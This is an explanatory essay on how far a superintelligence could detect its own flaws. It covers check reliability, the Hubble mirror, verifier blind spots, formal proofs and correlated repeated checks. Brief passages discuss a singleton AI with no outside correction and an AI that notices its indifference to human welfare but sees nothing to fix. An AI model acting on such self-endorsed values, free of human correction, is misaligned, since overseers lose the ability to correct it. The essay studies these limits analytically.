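# Which flaws a superintelligence could find in itself, and which it could not

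## What it takes for a system to detect its own flaw

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), which included scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He left open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are worse than a person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

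People are often wrong about themselves, and other people tell them so. A superintelligence would get less of that help, because few people, if any, could follow its reasoning. It would have to rely more on self-audit, a search for its own flaws that uses only its own reasoning, data and standards. Self-audit would probably find a great many flaws, but flaws in the reasoning, data and standards used for the search would be harder to find.

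A system's ability to detect its own flaws matters most when it runs everything and has no rival to point out its mistakes. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else can threaten or thwart. In a world of many states, one that adopts a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors. Other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, better techniques may arrive from abroad, and the example of more flourishing countries may encourage reformers. Bostrom argues that none of this would happen in a bad singleton. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself to reduce the danger. But the system would decide whether to keep that variety, and it would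 have less reason to do so if it found nothing wrong with itself.

### When a check can reveal a flaw

A check is any procedure that is supposed to give different results depending on whether a flaw is present, but not every check does. A check can reveal a flaw only if a bad result is more likely when the flaw is present than when it is absent.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having a certain flaw, so that among 1,000 such systems, 100 have it and 900 do not. A check that catches the flaw 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm stops 90 of the flawed systems. The other 10 pass, as do all 900 sound systems, so 10 of the 910 that pass, or about 1.1%, are flawed.

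Now suppose the flaw is shared, meaning that the check has it too and therefore misses it. All thousand systems pass, including the 100 flawed ones, so a system that passes has a 10% chance of being flawed, the same as before the check.

Between these two cases lies a whole range. Let p be the probability of the flaw beforehand and c the share of flawed systems that the check catches. With no false alarms, a pass leaves the flaw with probability

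p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

If p is 10%, passing a check that catches half of flawed systems lowers the chance of a flaw to 5.3%. Passing a check that catches a tenth of them lowers it only to 9.1%. How much a pass lowers the chance depends on c, the share of flawed systems the check catches, and c can't be determined from the pass alone.

False alarms barely change how reliable a pass is, but they make a failure less reliable. If 100 of 1,000 systems are flawed, and the check catches 90% of those but also fails 5% of the sound ones, a system that passes still has only about a 1.2% chance of being flawed. But 45 of the 135 systems that fail are sound, so one alarm in three is a mistake, and whoever receives a bad result must decide whether to believe it.

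The detection condition is a minimum, and the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo requires more. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) restates her view that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that probably would have found it false or flawed if it were. A check that catches one flawed system in ten meets the detection condition but falls far short of hers, and the 9.1% figure above suggests that her stricter requirement is reasonable.

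The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. One complaint about it is that the rival hypothesis may be too easy to beat. A single white swan has probability 0.9 if 90% of swans are white and probability zero if all swans are black, so the ratio in favour of the first hypothesis is infinite. Yet the white swan does not rule out that only 30% of swans are white. Likewise, a system that compares favourably with one crudely broken version of itself has ruled out that version and perhaps little else.

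Mayo also objects that the Bayes factor ignores how investigators arrived at their hypothesis and their test. Many Bayesians reply that it should, because once the data are in, the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis made those data, not on what else the test might have shown. This dispute matters less for the calculation above, as long as c describes the whole procedure, including any choice about which results to keep.

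The choice of test data can ruin a check. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for a test with little or no capability of finding flaws, and gives an example from Duke University. Clinical trials there between 2007 and 2010 relied on a model that was meant to predict how a patient's cancer would respond to different chemotherapies. Over 100 patients signed up. The usual check on such a model is to hold back part of the data while building it and then see how well it predicts that part. According to a student who raised concerns, the developers removed over half of the original samples and included only those that fitted the model best in this check, so the model could hardly fail. When Baggerly and Coombes, at a different cancer centre, applied the same methods but kept the data used to build the model separate from the data used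 to test it, the predictions were no better than chance.

### Noticing, judging and correcting

A flaw is always a flaw by some standard. For a machine part, the standard is usually a specification, which states what a system or component should do. A telescope mirror with the wrong curve fails its specification, though the same disc of glass might make a good table top.

Other standards are more fundamental to a reasoner: its prior, its ontology and its utility function. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the evidence in question, such as the 10% in the calculation. An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to describe the world. A household budget with no column for money owed to friends has a gap in its ontology, and the debt can grow for years while the columns still add up. A utility function ranks outcomes numerically to represent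 what an agent wants. Route-planning software that scores routes only by travel time has a very simple one, which gives no weight to scenery. Any of these can be flawed, and most of the difficulty in detecting such a flaw arises because the system also relies on them when it judges whether it is flawed.

To correct its own flaw, a system must notice a difference between things that should agree, recognize that difference as its own error, and be motivated to fix it. The Hubble Space Telescope is an example of how one of these steps can happen without the next.

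Hubble went into orbit in April 1990 with a main mirror that was too flat away from its centre. The error was ten times larger than the tolerance, according to NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw*. The maker, the Perkin-Elmer Corporation, had shaped the mirror by repeatedly measuring its surface with reflected light and polishing away whatever seemed wrong. The measurements depended on a reflective null corrector, a device made of two small mirrors and a lens, and the lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the company's plan relied on this one device both to shape the mirror and to verify it. More careful polishing therefore reproduced the device's error more exactly in the mirror and also improved the mirror's test results.

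However, an instrument that imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror clearly showed the error in the null corrector, and a second null corrector, made only of lenses, clearly showed the error in the finished mirror. People at the time blamed both results on faults in the instruments that produced them. Some staff in the fabrication division were uneasy about the data, but Perkin-Elmer's design scientists and managers, like NASA's managers, testified that they had not known of any discrepancy.

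It was a bad mistake but an understandable one. Perkin-Elmer's plan treated the reflective null corrector as the only test with the required precision, and when less trusted instruments disagree with a trusted one, it is natural to guess that the less trusted ones are wrong. Something similar happened in the Duke case. Mayo relates that when the replication failed, one of the model's developers dismissed it, saying the other researchers had not used his method.

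Measurements taken during the manufacture of Hubble's mirror, which ended in the early 1980s, showed a discrepancy. Scientists and engineers did not treat it as an error until 1990, when both of the telescope's cameras showed the same distortion. In December 1993, astronauts corrected the distortion by installing optics that compensated for the mirror.

An AI system could detect a flaw in itself without wanting to fix it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI able to rewrite itself will fix whatever it currently considers a flaw. A system indifferent to human welfare could notice its indifference and see nothing to repair, since it would judge itself by the values it already had. The page compares this to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent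 and disciplined, and who would more likely become dangerous than kind. It grants that some people grow kinder as they learn more about themselves, but attributes this to motives they already had. The argument does not settle which values an AI would start with.

### Where a flaw would show

Flaws also differ in where they affect results. Some cause a prediction or a test to fail in ordinary use. For example, if a kitchen clock is ten minutes slow, its owner misses the train and then resets the clock.

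False beliefs about the physical world are mostly of this kind. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, on the same website, gives the example of an AI whose trainers want it to believe that the Earth is flat. They might succeed with an immature system. But the Earth's roundness affects how ships disappear over the horizon and how long shadows are. Eratosthenes used the shadows to calculate the planet's circumference in antiquity. An AI that got better at prediction in general would keep running into results that did not fit a flat Earth. Human scientists have found errors from much smaller discrepancies, such as the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that helped Einstein see that Newton's physics was wrong.

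The page concedes that a far-future civilisation with a deep understanding of minds could build a brilliant flat-Earth believer. Its argument is strong for the shape of the Earth because that fact is connected to so many others. A false belief with few such connections would conflict with other beliefs less often, and perhaps never.

Other flaws would show only in a test that the system would not run. A cook whose sense of taste has dulled puts too much salt in the soup, tries a spoonful and finds it right. A guest could tell the cook that it is too salty, but the cook sees no reason to ask. Perkin-Elmer, which made the Hubble telescope's flawed mirror, was in a similar position. NASA found that similar errors had occurred in other telescope programmes, and that people on the project had considered some simple tests for a major error but rejected them, at a time of great concern about cost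 and schedule. A system might decline a test because it would take too much time or money, or because the test looks pointless, a judgment that may itself come from the faulty faculty. Anyone who can make the system run the test and take the result seriously can still expose the flaw.

Finally, some flaws would not show up in any result available to the system. For example, a woman believes that her great-grandfather left his village because of a quarrel, when he actually left because of a debt. Everyone who knew has died and no letter survives, so she can't find the evidence that would correct her, however clever she is.

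A superintelligence could reach far more results than a person could, but not all of them. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts, supports this with chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better measurement helps only a little, because each further stretch of reliable forecast requires the initial uncertainty to shrink by another large factor, and quantum effects prevent it from shrinking to nothing. The argument concerns prediction, and Heninger and Johnson accept that the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, but it still counts against the idea that enough intelligence could reach every result. Mathematical logic also imposes limits, such as Löb's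 theorem, which restricts what a system can prove about its own proofs.

The evidence available to a system depends on its instruments, its data and the date, so a flaw it can't detect at one time may be detectable at another. While Hubble was on the ground, the error in its mirror could be seen only in measurements that the project either chose not to make or didn't believe. In orbit, the same error blurred the early images from both cameras, because starlight reached the mirror without passing through the null corrector used to test it on the ground.

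## Finding ordinary errors in code, hardware and reasoning

The flaw in Hubble's mirror was an ordinary error, one that any accurate measurement would reveal. Most mistakes in code, hardware and reasoning can be found in a similar way, by comparing the result with a specification, with what actually happens, or with a second calculation of the same quantity. A superintelligence could make far more of these comparisons than people can, and follow up more of the discrepancies, so it should find most of its ordinary errors.

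### Something to compare with

Testing a program means running it on some inputs and checking whether the outputs are what its specification requires. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on one input in 1,000. A thousand random tests have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one such input, and 5,000 tests have a 99.3% chance. But if the program fails on only one input in a billion, it will almost certainly pass all 5,000.

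A skilled tester does better than chance by reading the code and choosing inputs likely to break it, such as an empty file or the date 29 February. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at this, but it could not be perfect for every program, because Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether a program behaves as specified.

Redundant computation works even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose three computers do the same calculation, each fails with probability p, and the majority decides. At worst, computers that fail all give the same wrong answer. The vote then goes wrong if exactly two fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three fail, which has probability p³. Together these make

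3p² − 2p³.

A system can take the majority answer of three computers, each of which has an independent probability p of being wrong. If p is 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, so the two extra computers cut the error rate by a factor of more than thirty. If p is 10%, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If p is above 50%, the majority is wrong more often than a single computer.

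The formula assumes that faults are independent, meaning that one computer's failure does not make another's more likely. That is reasonable for a stray particle that flips a bit in one memory chip, but false for a mistake in a program that all three computers run. All three would then go wrong on the same inputs, the vote would be unanimous, and the failure rate would still be 1%.

Machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. A programmer states in a formal language what the program must do and writes a proof that it does so. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the proof, however long it is. The check also doesn't depend on how the proof was found, which makes the method attractive for a system whose reasoning people can't follow.

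A system can check its forecasts against what happens. If it gives each of 100 independent events a 90% chance and only 75 happen, its forecasts were almost certainly too confident, because with accurate probabilities the count would usually fall between 84 and 96. Ten events give much weaker evidence, since seven or fewer would happen about 7% of the time even if the probabilities were accurate. A system can therefore test its short-range forecasts quickly, but it needs a long time to collect enough results on rare or distant events.

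### Errors a model could correct but doesn't

A system may fail to correct an error that it is able to recognize. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests for this in language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. When a model fails to correct its own mistake, it either lacks the knowledge to do so or has that knowledge and doesn't use it.

Tsui told these apart by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the answer 3 appears in the model's own reply, which the model can then continue. A model that corrects the user's error but not its own evidently has the knowledge to correct both.

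The experiment used 286 very easy questions, 1,313 school-level word problems with an error inserted into the working, and 448 problems in which the error came from a real model's solution. Tsui divides how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply by how often it does so when the error is the user's, then subtracts the result from one. For example, a model with rates of 21.3% and 60% would score 1 − 0.213/0.6, or 64.5%. Tsui's average across 14 openly available models was also 64.5%.

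Tsui calls this percentage the "Self-Correction Blind Spot". The phrase is a little misleading, because a blind spot usually means the errors that a check never catches, and these models could catch the errors in question. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average fell by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

The most likely cause is the text used to teach the models to answer questions. People prefer polished answers, so few examples contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in several widely used collections and found that the typical example had none. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the typical example had between 30 and 170. Reasoning models also showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests.

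To test this explanation, Tsui trained one small model further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, yet the model improved on mathematical problems, which suggests that it had learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

Tsui also found part of the mechanism inside two small models. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's internal state when the error was its own and when it was the user's, and called the result a "conversational-role direction". Subtracting this difference while the model processed its own error made it correct itself more often, whereas a random change of the same size mostly had little effect. "Wait" hardly moved the internal state along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

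Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that a model's own error grows as the model keeps writing, and that the blind spot appears exactly when a certain growth factor is at least 1. They also claim that a word like "Wait" works exactly when its effect exceeds a threshold, but their proof concludes that the effect must be below the threshold. The claim is odd even as stated, because whenever the growth factor is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect would work. They report that their predictions closely fit the measured rates, but that fit is weak support until the explanation is repaired, and Tsui's experiments are better evidence.

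A reminder, further training or a change in how a system presents its work to itself may be enough to bring out a latent ability to find errors. A superintelligence that knew it was too easy on its own work could review that work as though a stranger had sent it. None of this helps if the system lacks the knowledge it needs to recognize the error. For example, someone who believes that whales are fish will miss that mistake in a stranger's essay as well as in their own.

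It is uncertain how often models miss their own errors in practice despite knowing enough to catch them. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as if they came from the user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share that the models knew enough to catch. The rest may include many errors that the models could not have recognized regardless of where they appeared. The 64.5% figure therefore does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use.

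Two commercial models from Anthropic also had the blind spot, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%. Both are now several generations old. Reasoning models hardly have the problem, so it may well mostly disappear.

### Faults in software and mathematics

More recent models can find faults that specialists had not found. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic spent $100,000 using its model Claude Mythos Preview to search for cryptographic weaknesses, and the model found some. Its instructions were not to look for easy ones. Security suits this sort of work because an investigator can often test a proposed attack by trying it.

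Errors are harder to find in mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By August, it had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

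In October OpenAI published a much larger set of results by an unreleased model. The set contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and only about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and clarifying assumptions. A wrong sign is a very ordinary error, but this one survived in research-level work by one of the strongest mathematical systems in existence. Lean would have rejected any proof that relied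 on it.

Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Finding it would be a late success for the developer's checking if OpenAI did so, but the checking would have failed if outside experts found it first.

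Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician cited by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that were not checked in Lean, which are the majority. OpenAI may have formalized the results that were easiest to formalize, so the release is not a clean comparison of checked and unchecked work. Even so, the checked proofs deserve more trust because a computer has gone through every step.

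Formal checking also appears to take relatively little time. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. If that ratio is typical, a superintelligence should have time to check its important mathematics.

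### When the checked system outgrows the checker

Greater intelligence may not eliminate the remaining errors. A more intelligent system makes fewer mistakes and is better at spotting them, but the ones it still makes may be harder to spot.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured this with one fixed checker. Models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), attempted school mathematics problems. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then judged each solution from the problem and the working, without seeing the correct answer. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The differences among the three largest models were within the margin of error, so the rise seems to level off.

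Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler mistakes. Alternatively, stronger models may get the easy problems right, so their remaining mistakes are mostly on hard problems, where the checker is also weak. Either way, the checker catches a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes.

The stronger model's approved answers can still be more reliable. Suppose a weak model gets 60 problems in 100 wrong, and the checker accepts all of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones. About 7 wrong answers get through alongside 40 right ones, so about 15% of the approved answers are wrong. If a strong model gets only 10 in 100 wrong and the checker accepts 55% of those, 5 or 6 wrong answers get through alongside 90 right ones, so about 6% of the approved answers are wrong. But the check contributes less to the strong model's reliability, because it cuts the error rate only from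 10% to about 6%, compared with 60% to about 15% for the weak model.

Using a stronger model as the checker helps. In a second experiment, with harder problems, Rajput and colleagues kept the answering model the same and changed the checker. The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 42% with gpt-4o-mini to between 5% and 9% with two stronger models, although these figures are based on only about 78 wrong answers. One of the stronger checkers, gpt-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

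The checker's job gets harder as the answering model improves and easier as the checker itself improves. Rajput and colleagues did not improve both at once, so their results don't settle which effect would be larger. The results refute the idea that a check which works on today's systems will keep working as those systems improve, but they don't show that a superintelligence would be worse at checking itself than current models are.

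Rajput and colleagues identified wrong answers by comparing each answer with the known correct one. This takes almost no intelligence, and it caught every mistake that gpt-4o-mini had accepted. A superintelligence will often be able to arrange a similar comparison, which will make its errors easy to find however subtle they are. When it can't, it has to rely on its judgment, which may have the same weakness that produced the error.

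Relying on judgment can also hide a decline. In another part of the study, Rajput and colleagues tried to improve a 7-billion-parameter model by repeatedly retraining it on corrected versions of the answers that the checker had rejected, but the model got worse. The true error rate of the whole system's answers varied between 14% and 32%, while the checker's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, so the exact path could easily have been different, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

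A checker weaker than the system it checks can also raise false alarms, which can be hard to recognize. Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's most striking October results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the model called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Lee's experiment could not show whether the model had caught a real error or failed to follow a correct argument.

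### Where a proof stops

A formal proof avoids these problems of judgment, but it establishes only its formal statement, under the assumptions in that statement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs of correctness. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, often so that the service keeps running when one of them crashes. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never.

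Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. They looked in particular for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, but found none. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs of that kind, so the proofs evidently worked as intended.

Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the proven part of a program to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers had assumed that a request would always arrive from the network in one piece, and the server crashed when one arrived in parts. Verdi also erased its old saved copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Verdi's correctness proof did not cover memory use, and the proven code ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

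Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could cause the tools to approve incorrect programs.

Most of these are still ordinary errors. Someone who doubts the assumption about the network can send a request in pieces and watch what happens. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that automate such tests and detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A superintelligence could test its own software this way and would probably do it better.

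The last two bugs were in the specifications. One was in a sample program that came with Chapar, in which one user uploads a photo and then posts a message saying so. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see the message could also see the photo. Instead, after finding that the message read "Uploaded", it mistakenly checked that the message was not empty, so the check always passed, even if the photo was missing.

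The other was in IronFleet. If a request to transfer money arrives twice, the server should transfer the money only once. IronFleet's code handled duplicate requests correctly, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this protection off, and the altered program still passed verification.

The proof checker had not made a mistake, and a perfect checker would also have approved the seven-line change. A proof of this kind shows that the program meets its specification if certain assumptions hold. This remains true when a network violates the assumptions or when the specification omits something that users need. The checker compares the program with the specification, but it does not check whether the real network satisfies the assumptions or whether the specification matches what people wanted.

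Fonseca and colleagues suggest looking for gaps in a specification by deliberately disabling parts of a program and checking whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification does not require the disabled part. This would have shown that IronFleet's specification did not cover duplicate requests, but not whether it should have. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the omission and that duplicates fell outside the standard they had set out to meet. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug, because applications generally expect protection against duplicates. More verification would not have resolved the disagreement, since both sides accepted the proof.

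## How much repeated checking adds when the checks share a flaw

A superintelligence could check its work far more often than any human organization could, either by repeating a check a billion times or by having a billion copies of itself run it once each. Even when a single check misses many errors, repeating it works well if each run gives every remaining error a fresh chance of being caught, but much less well if the same errors keep getting through.

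### Independent checks

Suppose a system has produced 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. A check passes all of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and the system keeps only the answers that pass. After one check, 300 wrong answers remain, so an answer that has passed is right with probability 1,000/1,300, or 76.9%. If each later check also passes 30% of the wrong answers that reach it, 90 remain after the second check, and the expected number after the tenth is about 0.006.

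The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives it from Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability that an answer is right before the check, β the probability that the check passes a right answer, and α the probability that it passes a wrong one. Among the answers that pass, the odds are

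pβ / ((1 − p)α) = p/(1 − p) × β/α.

Each pass therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, β/α. In the example the factor is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so ten passes multiply the odds by about 170,000.

Under this rule, repeating even a very weak check would be enough. A check that passes every right answer and 90% of the wrong ones multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.11 per pass, but 132 passes multiply them by more than a million.

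### When the same errors keep passing

The rule assumes that a wrong answer which has passed one check is no more likely than any other wrong answer to pass the next. Han (2026) drops this assumption in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. In Han's model, each wrong answer has its own chance of passing, because some errors are obvious and others are convincing.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 wrong answers each have a 10% chance of passing a check, and the other 500 each have a 50% chance. The average is still 30%, and the first check still leaves 300 wrong answers, but 250 of them are from the second group. The second check leaves 130 wrong answers instead of 90, and the third leaves 63 instead of 27. The check hasn't changed, but it has already removed most of the errors it was good at catching, so most of those that remain are ones it catches only half the time.

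If the check always passes right answers, the probability that an answer is right after passing every check is

r = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)m),

where p₀ is the starting probability that it is right and m is the average chance that a wrong answer passes all the checks. With independent checks, m shrinks by the same factor every time. When the chances vary from error to error, it shrinks more and more slowly.

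In Han's example, half of the answers are right at the start, and a single check catches 70% of errors on average. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means the verdicts are unrelated and 1 means they always agree.

| Checks passed | Probability right, assuming independence | Probability right in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.867 |
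| 3 | 0.974 | 0.913 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.999994 | 0.982 |

After ten checks, someone who assumed the checks were independent would expect about one accepted answer in 170,000 to be wrong, but in the model about one in 55 is. Han is an independent researcher. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, so they don't describe any actual system.

This slowdown might not matter to a superintelligence. In Han's example every error has some chance of being caught, so the probability that an answer is right still approaches 1 as checks are added. It takes about 1,500 checks to match ten independent ones, which is feasible for a system that can run a billion.

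### The ceiling

More checks stop helping when there are errors that the check never catches. Let b be the share of errors in this blind spot. After enough checks every other wrong answer has failed, and Han shows that the probability of being right can rise no higher than

r = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)b).

If p₀ is 0.5 and b is 0.05, then out of 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, all the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones pass every check. An answer that has passed a billion checks is therefore right with probability 1,000/1,050, or about 95.2%. A single check that caught 95% of all errors would give the same probability.

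The maximum reliability that repeated checking can reach depends heavily on how reliable the first attempt was. A system that is already 99% likely to be right can reach 99.95% with the same blind spot. The blind spot lowers that maximum most when the first attempt was unreliable, which is also when the system has most reason to check.

Measuring b is hard. Han simulated two cases that differ only in how the check treats the most convincing tenth of the errors. In one case it never catches them, and the ceiling is 0.91. In the other it catches each of them 3% of the time, so there is no ceiling below 1. The two cases gave nearly the same results with five verdicts per error, and clearly different results only with 50. In general, it takes on the order of 1,000 verdicts to distinguish an error the check never catches from one it catches once in 1,000 tries.

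A superintelligence could produce enough verdicts for Han's method, but it would also need a collection of its own wrong answers, identified by other means, such as running a program or comparing with a known result. If no method available to the system reveals a certain kind of error, that kind will be missing from the collection, and the estimate of b will not account for it. Another system's mistakes are a poor substitute, because the check may be good at catching those and bad at catching the system's own.

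Training a model on the errors a check catches would not necessarily reduce the errors it misses. Rajput and colleagues tried such training and it made a model worse, but they also analyse what would happen if it worked. Wrong answers that the check accepts never produce a correction, so the error rate should settle near the share of answers that were wrong and accepted at the start. It can fall further if what the model learns from one mistake carries over to others. The only support for this comes from a simulation.

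### When more checks do harm

Unlike the check described so far, real checks also reject some right answers. If right answers differ in how likely they are to pass, later checks can remove right answers faster than wrong ones.

Han gives an example in which half of the answers are right at the start, and a check passes 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of right answers among those that pass every check rises to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after 20 and continues towards zero. Under the independence rule, it would have risen to nearly 100%. The share falls because few right answers are plain enough to pass almost every time, while a larger share of wrong ones are convincing enough to do so, and a long run of checks therefore leaves mainly convincing errors.

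The result depends on requiring an answer to pass every check. A system could instead accept answers that pass most of their checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tests this using eight language models' verdicts on answers to 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen model with the majority of nine such verdicts. Using the majority raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The extra verdicts made almost no difference to how often the final answer was right.

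The same procedure helped, however, on a set of difficult science questions. Nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of right ones. When the system chose among 64 candidate answers, its success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. A majority vote makes the final verdict on each answer more likely to match the one most judges would give, so it helps when that verdict is right and hurts when it is wrong.

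These data show that real checkers can share many errors, but they don't give a value for b, because a wrong answer that fools six of eight judges is still caught by the other two.

### Different methods and different evidence

Han's ceiling applies to repeated runs of one checker, or to a group of checkers with the same blind spot. In the model, each error has the same probability of passing every check, and each check is a new draw. Han tested the mathematics only on synthetic data and acknowledges that checks that differ in kind would need a richer model.

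One system can run different kinds of checks. It can solve an equation by algebra and then put the solution back into the equation, or design a bridge by calculation and then load a scale model until it breaks. Suppose a second kind of check also never catches 5% of errors, and the errors it misses are independent of those the first kind misses. Both kinds then miss only 0.25% of errors, and the ceiling in the example rises from 95.2% to 99.75%. If both kinds miss exactly the same errors, the ceiling stays at 95.2%.

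Checkers that use different methods can still make the same mistakes, because they may share a false assumption. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors made by a different type of checker, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

Aksu points out that checks which all use the same evidence, however much their methods differ, can't together be more reliable than the best possible judgment from that evidence. If a smudged receipt could equally well read £18 or £13, rereading it with a hundred methods won't settle which, although the shop's records might.

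This limit is less restrictive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the best possible judgment may be far better than any the system has made so far, so analyzing old evidence better can still reveal errors. Second, in mathematics, the statement of a problem determines whether a proposed answer is right, so no evidence is missing. Any limit there comes from the system's methods, which it may be able to improve. Questions about the physical world are different because the data may not contain the fact needed to answer them.

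### A billion copies

Running the checks on copies changes the speed more than the result. If the copies are exact, receive the same input and use no randomness, they all give the same answer, just as three computers running the same faulty program do. If their answers vary, a vote among them can help a great deal, but only up to a limit.

Suppose each copy answers yes-or-no questions. On 95% of the questions it has an 80% chance of being right, and on the other 5% it has a 40% chance, so a single copy is right 78% of the time. With a billion copies, the majority is almost certain to be right on the first group and wrong on the second. Taking a majority vote therefore raises overall accuracy from 78% to 95%, but on the questions that mislead most copies, it lowers the chance of being right from 40% to almost zero. Aksu proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the error rate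 of the vote approaches the share of questions on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Correlation also limits how much each extra vote adds. If γ is the correlation between two voters' errors, then n voters give a result about as steady as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and no number of them is worth more than that. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.53, between a checker's errors on eight answers to the same question. By this formula the eight are worth about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero when the checker only had to ignore differences in formatting, and between 0.38 and 0.69 when it had to interpret fractions, intervals and other structured answers.

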